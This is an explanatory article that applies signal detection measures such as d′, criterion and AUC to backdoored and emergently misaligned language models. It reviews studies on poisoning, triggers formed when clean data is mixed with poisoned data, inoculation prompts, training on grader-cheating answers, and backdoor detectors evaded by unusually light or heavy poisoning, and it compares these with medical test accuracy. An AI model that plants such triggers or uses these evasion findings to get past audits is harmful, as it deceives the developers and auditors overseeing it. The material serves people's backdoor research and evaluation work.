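Distillation moved the criterion a long way in all four models, with no significant change in slope. The samples were small, so this is only weak evidence that the slope stayed the same, and a stricter test confirmed that it stayed about the same in only two of the models. However, the models' AUC, which doesn't depend on where the criterion is, stayed within 0.02 of its earlier value on five outside benchmarks.

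Training on the correct answers moved both quantities. Some of the change in the criterion follows from the steeper slope, because this version of the criterion behaves like c divided by d′. If Qwen3-8B's odds of saying yes at a score of zero had stayed the same, the steeper slope alone would have lowered its criterion from 2.33 to about 1.0. It fell to −0.02, so the training also made the model more inclined to act. By the same calculation, the criterion in the other three models also shifted more than the steeper slope explains.

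Distillation shifted readiness on all six outside benchmarks, in the same direction for every model and training run. Training on correct answers increased sensitivity, raising accuracy by 17 to 24 points, but this gain did not appear on the outside benchmarks. If backdoors behave similarly, training a model to be generally reluctant to misbehave could also work on inputs that nobody tested, while training it to ignore particular triggers might not. This is a guess based on four models answering questions about tools.

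It is also unclear how much of the distilled shift is a shift toward acting. When the researchers reversed the questions so that "no" meant act, most of the shift changed sign, which means that the models had become more likely to answer "yes" even when it meant not acting. On two benchmarks with no yes-or-no answer, the distilled models still moved further toward acting than models trained only to favor "yes". For Qwen3-8B, though, training only to favor "yes" reproduced half to three quarters of the effect. Similarly, a developer who tries to reduce a backdoored model's disposition to write German might only suppress a few common German opening words.

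### Temperature

Temperature controls how randomly a language model picks its words. The software divides the model's logits by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a low temperature makes the most likely word nearly certain and a high one raises the probability of unlikely words. Since the logits themselves don't change, one might expect temperature to shift the criterion without changing sensitivity, as rewards and penalties do in experiments on people.

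*LLMs as Signal Detectors* registered that prediction in advance and found it to be wrong. Three models with seven or eight billion parameters answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for 168,000 trials in all. The evidence on each trial was the average log-probability of the words in the model's answer, and a correct answer counted as the signal. AUC therefore measures how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. These are the results for trivia questions at the lowest and highest temperatures:

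| | AUC at 0.1 | AUC at 2.0 | c at 0.1 | c at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B-Instruct** | 0.738 | 0.809 | −2.85 | −2.07 |
| **Mistral-7B-Instruct** | 0.620 | 0.764 | −2.88 | −2.56 |
| **Llama-3-8B-Base** | 0.751 | 0.857 | −2.51 | −1.43 |

Both quantities rose with temperature, but not because the models knew more. Accuracy fell in every condition, from 59.2% to 33.6% for the base model on trivia. A higher temperature changes the answer as well as the model's confidence in it. The model samples improbable answers more often, and these are usually wrong, but their low probability makes the mistakes easy to detect. This is like an experiment on people in which changing the rewards also changes the flashes on the screen.

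Telling the models to be bolder or more cautious didn't move the criterion (c) cleanly either. The cautious instruction made the two instruction-tuned models refuse 8% to 11% of questions, barely changed c, and lowered sensitivity somewhat.

The study also measured ROC curves, which can be used to check the equal-width assumption behind calculating d′ from one pair of rates. On z-score axes, their slopes ran from 0.52 to 0.84, whereas equal widths would give a slope of 1. Taken at face value, these slopes mean that the evidence for correct answers was 1.2 to 1.9 times as spread out as the evidence for wrong ones. For the base model, estimates from a fitted model point the other way, with the evidence for wrong answers 1.17 times as spread out as the evidence for correct ones on one set of questions and 1.38 times on the other. Equal widths are therefore a poor assumption here, but it is uncertain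 which distribution is wider for the base model.

This affects two of the paper's other conclusions. The paper describes Mistral as better than Llama-3-Instruct at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, because at a temperature of 1.0 Mistral's fitted d_a is 1.97 and Llama's is 1.39. But Llama has the higher AUC, 0.773 compared with 0.713, and the paper advises caution about Mistral's d_a. The paper also suggests that instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, mainly shifts the criterion. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama have almost the same d_a, but their AUCs are 0.836 and 0.773, a gap nearly as large as the smallest effect of temperature in the study. AUC deserves more weight in both cases because it needs fewer assumptions.

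Temperature would probably affect a backdoor differently, because the tester counts the model's outputs and doesn't measure its confidence. Suppose that Model B, the precise version of the Ada Quill model, gives odds of 9 to 1 in favor of German on every triggered prompt and 999 to 1 against it on every other prompt. If the only two options are German and not German, doubling the temperature takes the square root of the odds. The hit rate falls from 90% to 75%, the false alarm rate rises from 0.1% to 3%, d′ drops from 4.37 to 2.55, and c falls from 0.90 to 0.60. Real prompts vary more than this, but the example shows why evaluations at different temperatures could produce different values of d′ and c for the same weights.

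### Diluting bad data

Training data changes a model more deeply than steering or temperature does. Dubiński and colleagues tried several recipes besides their mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation. The first row below gives their account of the original result with undiluted insecure code. The last two columns, which they don't report, apply the standard formulas to their rates.

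| Training data for GPT-4o | H (coding cue) | F (no cue) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Insecure code only** | 65% | 20% | 1.23 | 0.23 |
| **90% insecure code, 10% conversation** | 25.0% | under 0.4% | over 1.98 | over 1.66 |
| **20% insecure code, 80% conversation** | 22.3% | under 0.4% | over 1.89 | over 1.71 |
| **Insecure code, then 10,000 conversations** | 0.41% | about 0.04% | about 0.7 | about 3.0 |

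Dilution made the model much less disposed to misbehave, raising c by about 1.5. It also seems to have made the model better at discriminating coding prompts from others. If only c had changed, d′ would have stayed at 1.23, and with a false alarm rate under 0.4%, the model would have misbehaved on less than 8% of coding prompts. Dubiński and colleagues found that it did so on 22.3%.

Dilution may instead have moved only the criterion. If the evidence on coding prompts is about 1.6 times as variable as the evidence on other prompts, the undiluted model and the 20% mixture can lie on a single ROC curve. That ratio corresponds to a slope of 0.63, which is within the range that *LLMs as Signal Detectors* found for trivia. The trivia result doesn't establish the slope for misaligned answers, but it makes this explanation hard to dismiss. The cues also differed, because the undiluted result comes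 from an earlier study with its own coding prompts. Measuring several points on each model's ROC curve would settle whether d′ really rose.

By contrast, training on ordinary conversation after the insecure code probably weakened the link between the coding cue and misaligned answers, as well as making such answers less likely overall. After 10,000 examples of conversation, the cue still raised the rate of misaligned answers tenfold, which Dubiński and colleagues present as a warning that the problem had survived. But d′ had fallen. If only the criterion had changed, about 1.7% of answers with the cue would have been misaligned, or about 11% if the slope were 0.63. The actual rate was 0.41%.

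The evidence for that is thin. The researchers took 100 answers to each of eight questions from each of three models, so 0.41% is about ten misaligned answers and 0.04% is about one. Two more misaligned answers without the cue would cut d′ to about 0.4. It is safer to conclude that misbehavior was rare both with and without the cue, though a deployed model that handles millions of coding requests would produce many bad answers at a rate of 0.41%.

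### What an average over questions hides

All these rates are averages over eight questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world or how to make money quickly, and the results differ greatly between questions. For GPT-4o, the average rate under the coding cue rises steadily with the share of insecure code, but on some questions, including one that asks the model to name a single wish, the rate peaks at an intermediate share and then falls. Dubiński and colleagues trained extra models to check whether this pattern was noise, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough didn't overlap.

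Pooling questions can therefore produce a d′ that doesn't apply to any of them. Suppose the model misbehaved on only half of the questions, at rates of 44.6% with the cue and 0.8% without it. On those questions, d′ would be 2.27 and c would be 1.27. Averaged over all the questions, the rates would be 22.3% and 0.4%, giving a d′ of 1.89 and a c of 1.71. The averages would make the model look less discriminating and more reluctant to misbehave than it is on the questions where it misbehaves.

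In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes, 20% of the data, contained poison. They then added a nautical detail to ordinary questions. The rate of misaligned answers was 8.7% for a question about being bored on a fishing trip and 1.4% for one about choosing guests for a seafood dinner. The same questions without the nautical detail produced no misaligned answers. A tester who chose the dinner question would have needed about 200 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer.

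### Inoculation prompts

Developers sometimes have to train on data that contains bad behavior. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction that requests the behavior, so that the model is less likely to show it when nobody asks. In signal detection terms, the developer hopes to lower the false alarm rate by making the behavior depend on the instruction. If that works, the instruction becomes a trigger. The forum post *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* makes this argument, using small experiments with one training run per data point.

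In an extreme case, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless-looking questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions shared an unusual formatting instruction. When the researchers repeated that instruction and asked the model its name, the model said Hitler 31% of the time. They then trained new models with the added system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of these models gave the name nearly every time with that prompt and almost never without it.

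If those rates were 1% and 99%, d′ would be 4.65 and c would be zero. The models kept their full ability to adopt the persona, and inoculation tied the persona to a very reliable trigger. This link was new, because the same prompt reduced the rate to zero in models trained without it.

Those values apply only when the control prompts contain no instruction. The inoculated models also gave the name when told "When roleplaying, be funny!", at rates from zero to 90% depending on the training run. Some also gave it when told the opposite, never to adopt unexpected characters. d′ would be much lower if such near-trigger inputs were used as the control set.

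Trigger discrimination also depends on the target behavior. On the eight general questions, the same inoculated models gave misaligned answers 13% of the time with the inoculation prompt and 6% without it, a d′ of only 0.43. An evaluator could accurately describe the trigger in these models as almost perfect or as weak, depending on which behavior she measured.

Who writes the training examples also matters. When GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong trivia answers from examples it had written, the exact inoculation prompt produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the examples. Similar but harmless prompts produced none. Training on the model's own answers reduced the effect and narrowed the trigger, but a repeat with Qwen3-32B did not show the same benefit.

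### Clean data that creates a trigger

In all the cases so far, the bad data alone would have taught the model something, and the other data or the added prompt limited when the model showed it. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where the bad data taught the model almost nothing until clean data was added.

Their main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another through seemingly unrelated data. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered ordinary English questions in German. Then they trained another fresh copy on the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. That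 copy answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

Longer training doesn't explain this, because training for the same number of steps on the 5,000 lists alone produced no German. A shortage of examples doesn't explain it either, since training on 100,000 of Michael's lists without clean data produced at most 4.0% German. The effect vanished when the researchers removed the names from all the lists.

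The 72% hit rate comes from 150 answers and the zero false-alarm rate from 750. Adding half a false alarm to correct for the zero gives a d′ of about 3.8 and a c of about 1.3. For the copy trained only on Michael's lists, both rates are zero, so we can't tell from the formulas whether it discriminated at all. It might have learned to recognize Michael perfectly but had too weak a disposition to act on it.

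Measurements inside the models make that unlikely. Clarke and colleagues measured how far training had pushed each model's activations toward German. On their scale, an explicit instruction to answer in German produces a push of 736. A copy trained on 100,000 of Michael's lists had moved by 100 when the prompt mentioned Michael and by 51 when it mentioned someone else. The copy trained on the mixture had moved by 600 for Michael and by roughly 30 for the others. The first copy had become slightly more inclined to write German for everybody, though not enough to show in its answers, while the second had learned to distinguish Michael from the others. These figures come from only one copy of each kind, but they illustrate how researchers can use activations to answer a question that they can't settle from the two rates alone.

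The same contrast appears in the behavior of a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Its training set contained 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in a corner and labeled as 7, along with correctly labeled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The trained network called nearly every patched 0 to 4 a 7, but it also did so for 83.5% of those digits without the patch, because it had mostly learned to label low digits as 7. Adding 9,000 ordinary images of 0 to 4 to the training set removed these false alarms. It also raised the patch's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5% on the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, which had never carried the patch in training.

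Whether dilution makes a model safer therefore depends on what distinguishes the bad examples. Clarke and colleagues tested this with a set of reckless financial advice that makes Qwen3-8B misaligned without any clean data mixed in. The trigger in this table is a system prompt that calls the model a malicious, evil assistant, and the ranges cover two training runs.

| Training data | Misaligned with trigger | Misaligned without trigger |
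|---|---|---|
| **1,500 bad examples, no trigger** | not tested | 19.0% to 25.0% |
| **The same, plus 30,000 clean examples** | not tested | 3.4% to 6.4% |
| **1,500 bad examples with trigger, plus 30,000 clean examples** | 49.4% to 54.2% | 3.3% to 5.4% |

The untrained model's rate was 4.8%. The two diluted models look equally safe on ordinary prompts, but the one in the third row has a d′ of about 1.8. Dilution removed the misbehavior in the second row, at least on the prompts the researchers tried, and in the third row it confined the misbehavior to prompts with the trigger. This trigger's wording suggests bad behavior, but a meaningless tag worked nearly as well in runs with 6,000 bad examples (39% to 44% with the tag and at most 3.6% without it).

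The paper also reports a weaker result for inoculation prompts. The bad examples were answers that cheated on simple tasks, each with a prompt that told the model to care only about passing the grading script. Qwen3-8B trained on these alone gave misaligned answers to general questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt. The rate was 15.7% when such examples made up 20% of the data and the rest were honest answers under a normal prompt. A reworded prompt that resembled the original but didn't mention grading produced a rate of 9.5%, and the normal prompt produced 4.5%.

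| Comparison, 20% mixture | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact trigger against normal prompt** | 15.7% | 4.5% | 0.69 | 1.35 |
| **Approximate trigger against normal prompt** | 9.5% | 4.5% | 0.38 | 1.50 |
| **Exact trigger against approximate trigger** | 15.7% | 9.5% | 0.30 | 1.16 |

d′ and c are again calculated from the paper's rates. The model responded to the approximate trigger about half as strongly as to the real one, as in the partial-activation experiments. The rates with the trigger are slightly too high because the researchers tested each model at whichever of five training stages had shown the most misalignment. This effect seems small, since models trained only on clean data and tested in the same way gave 5.4% misaligned answers under the cheating prompt, against 4.3% for the untrained model, a difference far too small to account for 15.7%.

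A bigger difficulty is that the same automated judge also rates about 4.3% of the untrained model's answers as misaligned. If those answers would have been bad whatever the training, they inflate both rates. Removing them with an older correction for guessing from psychology leaves about 12% with the exact trigger and 0.2% without it, which raises d′ from 0.69 to about 1.7. The true d′ could lie anywhere between those values, so a tester needs the untrained model's rate as well as the trained model's to judge how well the trigger works.

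The training algorithm can also affect discrimination. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give 19th-century bird names to a user named Michael and modern ones to other users. Training on the old names can make the model adopt a 19th-century persona. With AdamW, the usual algorithm for language models, the persona appeared in 16% to 80% of answers to Michael and at most 5% of answers to other users. With SGD, a simpler algorithm, it appeared in 8.8% of answers to Michael and 10.1% of answers to other users. The SGD model had acquired some of the disposition but no trigger, although the researchers caution that SGD may have trained it too little.

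### Why contrast matters

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression in which the German trait has two possible causes, the task of continuing lists of numbers and the name Michael. The two always occur together in Michael's lists, so either could explain the data. The regression penalizes large changes to the model, and attributing the trait to the task requires a smaller change because the task is a much more prominent feature than a name. The model therefore links German to lists of numbers. Ordinary questions contain no such lists, so it answers them in English even when they mention Michael.

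Lists for other users break the tie, because they contain the task without the trait. The share of the trait that the model attributes to the name is

L = 1 / [1 + K/n_p + K/(a + q·n_c)]

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. The number q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and K express how strongly the penalty counts against attributing the behavior to the task and the name. (The paper writes K as c, which is unrelated to the criterion.) Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and K = 1,500.

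With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, K/n_p is 0.3 and K/a is 30, so L is 1/31.3, or 0.03. Adding 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015, which raises L to 1/1.315, or 0.76. Adding 95,000 more poisoned examples instead leaves L at 0.03, because the last term stays at 30. If the clean examples are unrelated to the task, q is 0 and adding them also leaves L at 0.03.

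The experiments mostly agree with this. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions and answers brought the German rate back to zero. In the experiment on cheating, clean answers to the same kind of task gave 15.7% misaligned answers, general instructions 9.7%, and math problems 6.0%, which is no better than having no clean data. But the researchers chose the formula's constants to illustrate the idea and did not fit them. The formula also predicts that poisoned examples alone can never work, although 50,000 or more were enough for another model, Gemma-3-4b-it. It assumes that ordinary prompts without the name produce no German, so it can describe a trigger gaining strength but not a rise in general disposition.

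Clarke and colleagues note a parallel with the Rescorla–Wagner model, a theory of animal learning from 1972. Suppose a bright light and a faint tone always come on together just before an animal gets food. In the model, each pairing strengthens each cue's association with food in proportion to how noticeable the cue is, and learning stops once the two cues together fully predict the food. If the light is four times as noticeable as the tone, it ends up with 80% of the total association and the tone with 20%, so the animal would respond only weakly to the tone alone.

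If the experimenter now adds trials where the light comes on alone and no food follows, the light loses its association with food. The light and tone together then predict less food than arrives, so the tone's association strengthens on trials where both appear. Eventually the tone has the whole association and the light has none. Lists of numbers correspond to the light, and Michael's name corresponds to the tone. Earlier backdoor researchers used similar contrasts for another purpose. Yang and colleagues added correctly labeled fragments of a trigger to stop false alarms from a backdoor that already worked.

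The regression also suggests a risk in screening a dataset by training a model on it alone. A developer who tested Michael's 5,000 lists this way would find no effect and might approve them, but the backdoor would appear only after she combined them with harmless lists from elsewhere.

### Triggers that also cost coherence

A cue can make a model's answers incoherent as well as misaligned. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* describes a model trained on insecure code that gave misaligned answers 6% of the time and incoherent ones 33% of the time. In their inoculation experiments, Dubiński and colleagues left incoherent answers out of the total, while Clarke and colleagues kept them in as not misaligned. If the trigger makes answers less coherent, this choice affects the hit rate more than the false alarm rate, and so changes d′.

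In a small replication posted on a forum, an independent researcher fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 mostly harmless conversations as a control for another experiment. The software silently added the model's default system prompt, which introduces it as Qwen from Alibaba Cloud, to every example. After fine-tuning, that introduction acted as a trigger for misaligned answers, though the original model had given none with or without it. The d′ values below are recalculated from the posted counts.

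| Answers from the fine-tuned model | With the introduction | Without it | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misaligned, as a share of coherent answers** | 46 of 1,084 (4.2%) | 24 of 1,257 (1.9%) | 0.35 |
| **Misaligned, as a share of all answers** | 46 of 1,300 (3.5%) | 24 of 1,300 (1.8%) | 0.28 |
| **Incoherent** | 216 of 1,300 (16.6%) | 43 of 1,300 (3.3%) | 0.87 |

Counting all answers lowers d′ for misalignment by about a fifth. More importantly, the introduction separates incoherent answers from coherent ones far better than it separates misaligned answers from aligned ones. It may have mainly triggered a general drop in quality, with some of the bad advice as a by-product. Three of the 26 questions also accounted for nearly half of the effect on misalignment, which the averages don't show.

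*Self-Recognition Finetuning can Reverse and Prevent Emergent Misalignment* reports that removing the same default prompt from the harmful training data largely prevented emergent misalignment in a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. A tester who relies on the default settings could unknowingly include such a cue in every prompt, leaving her control set with no untriggered inputs. She can check for this by running the same questions without the default prompt, and by counting incoherent answers as a second target behavior with its own hit and false alarm rates.

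## What medical diagnosis learned about test accuracy

The values of d′ and c calculated so far depend heavily on which prompts the tester used and how she scored the answers. Medical researchers had the same problem decades ago, because they also judge a test by comparing its results with the truth in a table of four outcomes. In their table, the disease corresponds to the trigger, and a positive result corresponds to the target behavior.

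### Two vocabularies for one table

The word "sensitivity" causes the most confusion because in medicine it means the hit rate H, the share of people with the disease who test positive, not d′. Doctors call 1 − F, the share of people without the disease who test negative, the specificity. If a laboratory lowers its blood sugar threshold for diabetes, the test's medical sensitivity rises and its specificity falls, but its d′ should stay about the same.

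ROC analysis reached medicine through radiology. In 1960 the radiologist Lee Lusted pointed out that people who missed fewer cases of tuberculosis on chest X-rays tended to raise more false alarms, as if their results all lay on one curve. Many radiologists learned the method from Charles Metz's 1978 article *Basic Principles of ROC Analysis*. In 1988, Swets used the area under the curve in *Measuring the Accuracy of Diagnostic Systems* to compare medical imaging with weather forecasts, lie detectors and aptitude tests on a single scale.

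Doctors use several other measures, which Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, define. The positive likelihood ratio is the rate of positive results among people with the disease divided by the rate among people without it. The negative likelihood ratio does the same for negative results. Dividing the positive ratio by the negative one gives another common measure, the diagnostic odds ratio. The positive predictive value is the probability that someone who tests positive has the disease, and the negative predictive value is the probability that someone who tests negative doesn't. For the two versions of the Ada Quill model, most of these come out as follows:

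| | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sensitivity** | H | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **Specificity** | 1 − F | 0.60 | 0.999 |
| **Positive likelihood ratio** | H / F | 2.25 | 900 |
| **Negative likelihood ratio** | (1 − H) / (1 − F) | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| **Diagnostic odds ratio** | [H / (1 − H)] / [F / (1 − F)] | 13.5 | about 9,000 |
| **Positive predictive value, if 1 request in 10,000 is triggered** | see below | 0.02% | 8.3% |

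The positive likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, the same ratio that misled police about lineups. Doctors make better use of it by working out what a positive result means for an individual patient when the cutoff is fixed.

The diagnostic odds ratio is the closest of these measures to d′. Its logarithm is the log odds of a hit minus the log odds of a false alarm, which is the formula for d′ with log odds in place of z-scores. The diagnostic odds ratio stays constant as the cutoff moves if the evidence follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution.

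### Rare triggers and predictive values

Predictive values also depend on how common the disease is. Multiplying the odds of disease before the test by the positive likelihood ratio gives the odds after a positive result.

Suppose a model inserts a security flaw into its responses to 95% of triggered requests and 0.3% of others, and only one request in 100,000 contains the trigger. In ten million requests, 100 contain the trigger, and the model inserts a flaw into its responses to 95 of them. It also inserts a flaw into its responses to about 30,000 of the rest. The positive predictive value, which is the share of flawed responses that come from triggered requests, is therefore 95 out of 30,095, or about 0.3%.

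This model discriminates well by the usual measures, with a d′ of 4.39 and an AUC of 0.999. Raising its hit rate to 100% would barely change the predictive value, but cutting its false alarm rate to 0.03% would raise the predictive value to about 3%. The false alarm rate would have to be about one in 105,000 for half of the flaws to come from the trigger.

An evaluation of the same model with 1,000 triggered and 1,000 untriggered prompts would give the opposite impression. The tester would expect 950 hits and three false alarms, so 99.7% of the flaws in the results would come from triggered prompts. In *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) warn against reading predictive values from diagnostic studies with this design, because the investigator has chosen the ratio of sick to healthy people.

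The low predictive value matters most to someone investigating a flaw after deployment. She can't infer from the flaw that the request contained a trigger, and if she examines a hundred flawed outputs, she probably won't see the trigger. But the trigger is about 316 times as common in requests that produced flawed outputs as in requests overall. With enough logs and some idea of which features to check, she could find the trigger by comparing how often those features appear in the two groups.

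### Skill and threshold among radiologists

*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (2022), by David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu, is the closest medical counterpart to separating discrimination from disposition. It is a study of radiologists, who differ in how often they diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. Economists had usually attributed such differences to preferences, meaning that some doctors are more willing than others to give a diagnosis when they're unsure. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu also allowed for differences in skill.

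The study used more than four million possible cases of pneumonia from US Veterans Health Administration hospitals. Which radiologist read an X-ray depended largely on who was on duty, so radiologists at the same hospital saw similar patients. The study counted a case as missed if the radiologist reported no pneumonia but the patient was diagnosed with it on a return visit soon afterwards.

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu found that radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also tended to miss more of it. If radiologists differed only in their thresholds, those who diagnosed more would miss less, so the finding points to differences in skill. To illustrate, suppose two radiologists each read X-rays from 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have pneumonia.

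| | Diagnosed | Missed | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dr. Moss** | 108 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 3.34 | 0.39 |
| **Dr. Vance** | 152 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 2.25 | 0.28 |

Dr. Vance gives more diagnoses and still misses twice as many cases. No change of threshold could turn one doctor's results into the other's.

In reality nobody knows how many patients had pneumonia, so the researchers couldn't read the two rates from a table. Write S for the true share of patients with pneumonia, D for the share a radiologist diagnoses, and M for the share who have pneumonia that the radiologist misses. Then

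H = 1 − M/S

F = (D + M − S) / (1 − S)

Patients reach radiologists more or less at random, so S is about the same for every radiologist at a hospital. Dr. Moss has the higher hit rate and the lower false alarm rate whatever S is, so we can rank the two doctors without knowing S. To calculate the exact rates, we need an estimate of S. If S were 5% instead of 10%, Dr. Moss's hit rate would be 80% and the false alarm rate 7%. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu estimated S with a statistical model in which each radiologist sees a noisy, normally distributed signal and has a personal threshold, much as in signal detection theory.

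Differences in skill explained an estimated 39% of the variation in how often radiologists diagnosed pneumonia. In this model, the rest comes from thresholds, alone or in combination with skill. For missed cases, skill explained nearly 80% of the variation, according to a summary by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. Less skilled radiologists also tended to use lower thresholds, which is a sensible way to make up for poor discrimination when missing pneumonia is much worse than treating a healthy person. Requiring everyone to use the same threshold would remove this protection, and the researchers found that policies to improve skill would do more good.

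The estimates have weak points. Some patients may have developed pneumonia after the X-ray, and others may have gone to a different hospital when they got worse. The division into skill and threshold also depends on the model's assumption of normal distributions.

A similar study of backdoored models would be easier because a tester can give every model identical prompts and knows which ones contain the trigger. With a large collection of model organisms, she could work out how much of the variation in attack success comes from d′ and how much from c.

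Other medical researchers compute discrimination (d′) and criterion (c) directly. Pillong, Walzer and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound*, asked six examiners to judge whether 149 salivary gland growths were benign or malignant. Tissue samples had already established each diagnosis. The examiners differed in both discrimination and criterion. The one who discriminated best had six years of experience, while three of the others had 19 or more. All six misclassified the same four cases. Some errors therefore depended more on the case than on the examiner, which each examiner's d′ and c don't show.

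### Spectrum bias

Early writers on diagnosis hoped that a test's sensitivity and specificity would be fixed properties. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* explains that Lusted and his colleague Robert Ledley thought these rates depended on the disease and not on the group of people tested. David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein challenged this in 1978, observing that studies often included too narrow a range of patients, such as only those who were obviously ill or obviously well. A test that separates those two groups may do much worse with the doubtful cases that doctors need it for. Researchers call this spectrum bias, or the spectrum effect.

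Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary test for bacterial infection in people with coughs and colds. One study compares 40 patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic, all with bacterial infections, with 60 patients from its orthopedic clinic. Another tests the general population. In the last column, 10% of people who see a family doctor with these symptoms are assumed to have a bacterial infection.

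| | H | F | d′ | c | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hospital patients** | 0.97 | 0.03 | 3.76 | 0.00 | 78% |
| **General population** | 0.72 | 0.08 | 1.99 | 0.41 | 50% |

The test is the same in both rows, but its d′ falls by almost half. A doctor who relied on the hospital study would prescribe antibiotics too confidently. Correcting for how common the infection is would not fix this, because the hit rate and the false alarm rate themselves have changed.

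Most diseases come in degrees. If doctors define diabetes as a blood sugar level above some limit, a slightly inaccurate test will mostly misclassify people close to that limit, so its error rates depend on how many such people are in the study. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated two groups in which 20% of people were ill. The test's sensitivity was 85% in the group with many people near the limit and 98% in the group with few, and its specificity was 95% and 99%. That raises d′ from 2.7 to 4.4, although the test itself was the same. Similarly, most of the errors in Zhao and colleagues' umbrella backdoor were in frames near the edge of the defined trigger.

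In real studies, the choice of patients has had large effects on measured accuracy. Pavlou and colleagues cite a review of 184 accuracy studies in which designs that recruited sick and healthy people separately overestimated performance about threefold relative to designs that recruited a single group of patients. If the threefold figure refers to the diagnostic odds ratio, as is usual in such reviews, it corresponds to adding about 0.6 to a typical d′. Pavlou and colleagues also describe an analysis of MRI scans for ruptured breast implants, where the scans appeared 14 times as accurate in studies of women with symptoms as in studies of women without symptoms.

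Most backdoor evaluations also select their triggered and untriggered prompts separately. The triggered prompts contain the complete trigger, while the untriggered ones often come from a general collection that contains nothing resembling it. This is like evaluating a diagnostic test by comparing hospital patients with people who came in for a broken ankle.

### The same bias in backdoor detection

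Spectrum bias also affects auditors who screen whole models for backdoors. Here the models correspond to patients, and the spectrum is the range of ways someone might have planted a backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) tested three detectors. PICCOLO and DBS search for a string of text that makes a model misclassify its inputs. Meta Classifier learns to recognize backdoored models from statistics of their weights.

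The study began with an existing benchmark of 140 models that classify the sentiment of a text, half of them backdoored. A hit is a backdoored model that the detector flags, and a false alarm is a clean model that it flags. The hit and false-alarm rates determine d′ and c.

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PICCOLO** | 0.81 | 0.04 | 2.63 | 0.44 |
| **DBS** | 0.69 | 0.17 | 1.45 | 0.23 |
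| **Meta Classifier** | 0.69 | 0 (corrected to 0.007) | 2.95 | 0.98 |

DBS and Meta Classifier catch the same share of backdoored models, but Meta Classifier discriminates about twice as well.

Yan and colleagues then planted their own backdoors, varying how intensively they trained each model on the poisoned data. The benchmark's makers had used typical training settings, but an attacker has no reason to, since she only needs a backdoor that works often enough. Much lighter training than usual made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector, and so did much heavier training. In the worst case, Meta Classifier went from detecting every backdoored model to detecting none.

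Light and heavy training cause different problems for detectors that search for a trigger. After light training, the search may arrive at the right trigger, but the trigger's effect is too weak for the detector to recognize it as a backdoor. After heavy training, the model reacts to the exact trigger and hardly at all to similar text, so near matches do little to guide the search. A model with better trigger discrimination can therefore be harder for an auditor to catch. This fits Bullwinkel and colleagues' finding that fragments of a trigger help people who are looking for it.

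For these models, Yan and colleagues reported only the detectors' hit rates, which is less of a problem here than usual. If an auditor applies the same detector with the same cutoff to the same clean models, the false alarm rate can't depend on how the backdoored models were trained, so a lower hit rate must mean a lower d′. How far the result extends is less certain, because the team used only one kind of model, two datasets and three forms of trigger, and all the backdoors caused simple misclassification.

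### Verification bias

Doctors can measure a test's accuracy only for patients whose true condition they know. Confirming the condition may take surgery or a biopsy, which doctors seldom perform on people who have tested negative. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes showed in 1983 how this distorts a test's apparent accuracy and proposed a correction.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 imaginary patients who have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 patients, 75 of whom have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers, a hit rate of 91%, and raises a false alarm in 25 of the 60 people without cancer, or 42%.

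But those figures badly underrepresent patients with normal scans. Begg and Greenes's correction assumes that the patients who had biopsies are typical of everyone with the same scan result. Two thirds of the biopsied patients with abnormal scans had cancer, which suggests about 67 cancers among all 100 patients with abnormal scans. One eighth of the biopsied patients with normal scans had cancer, which suggests 50 among all 400. The scan therefore caught only 67 of about 117 cancers, or 57%, and its false alarm rate was about 9%.

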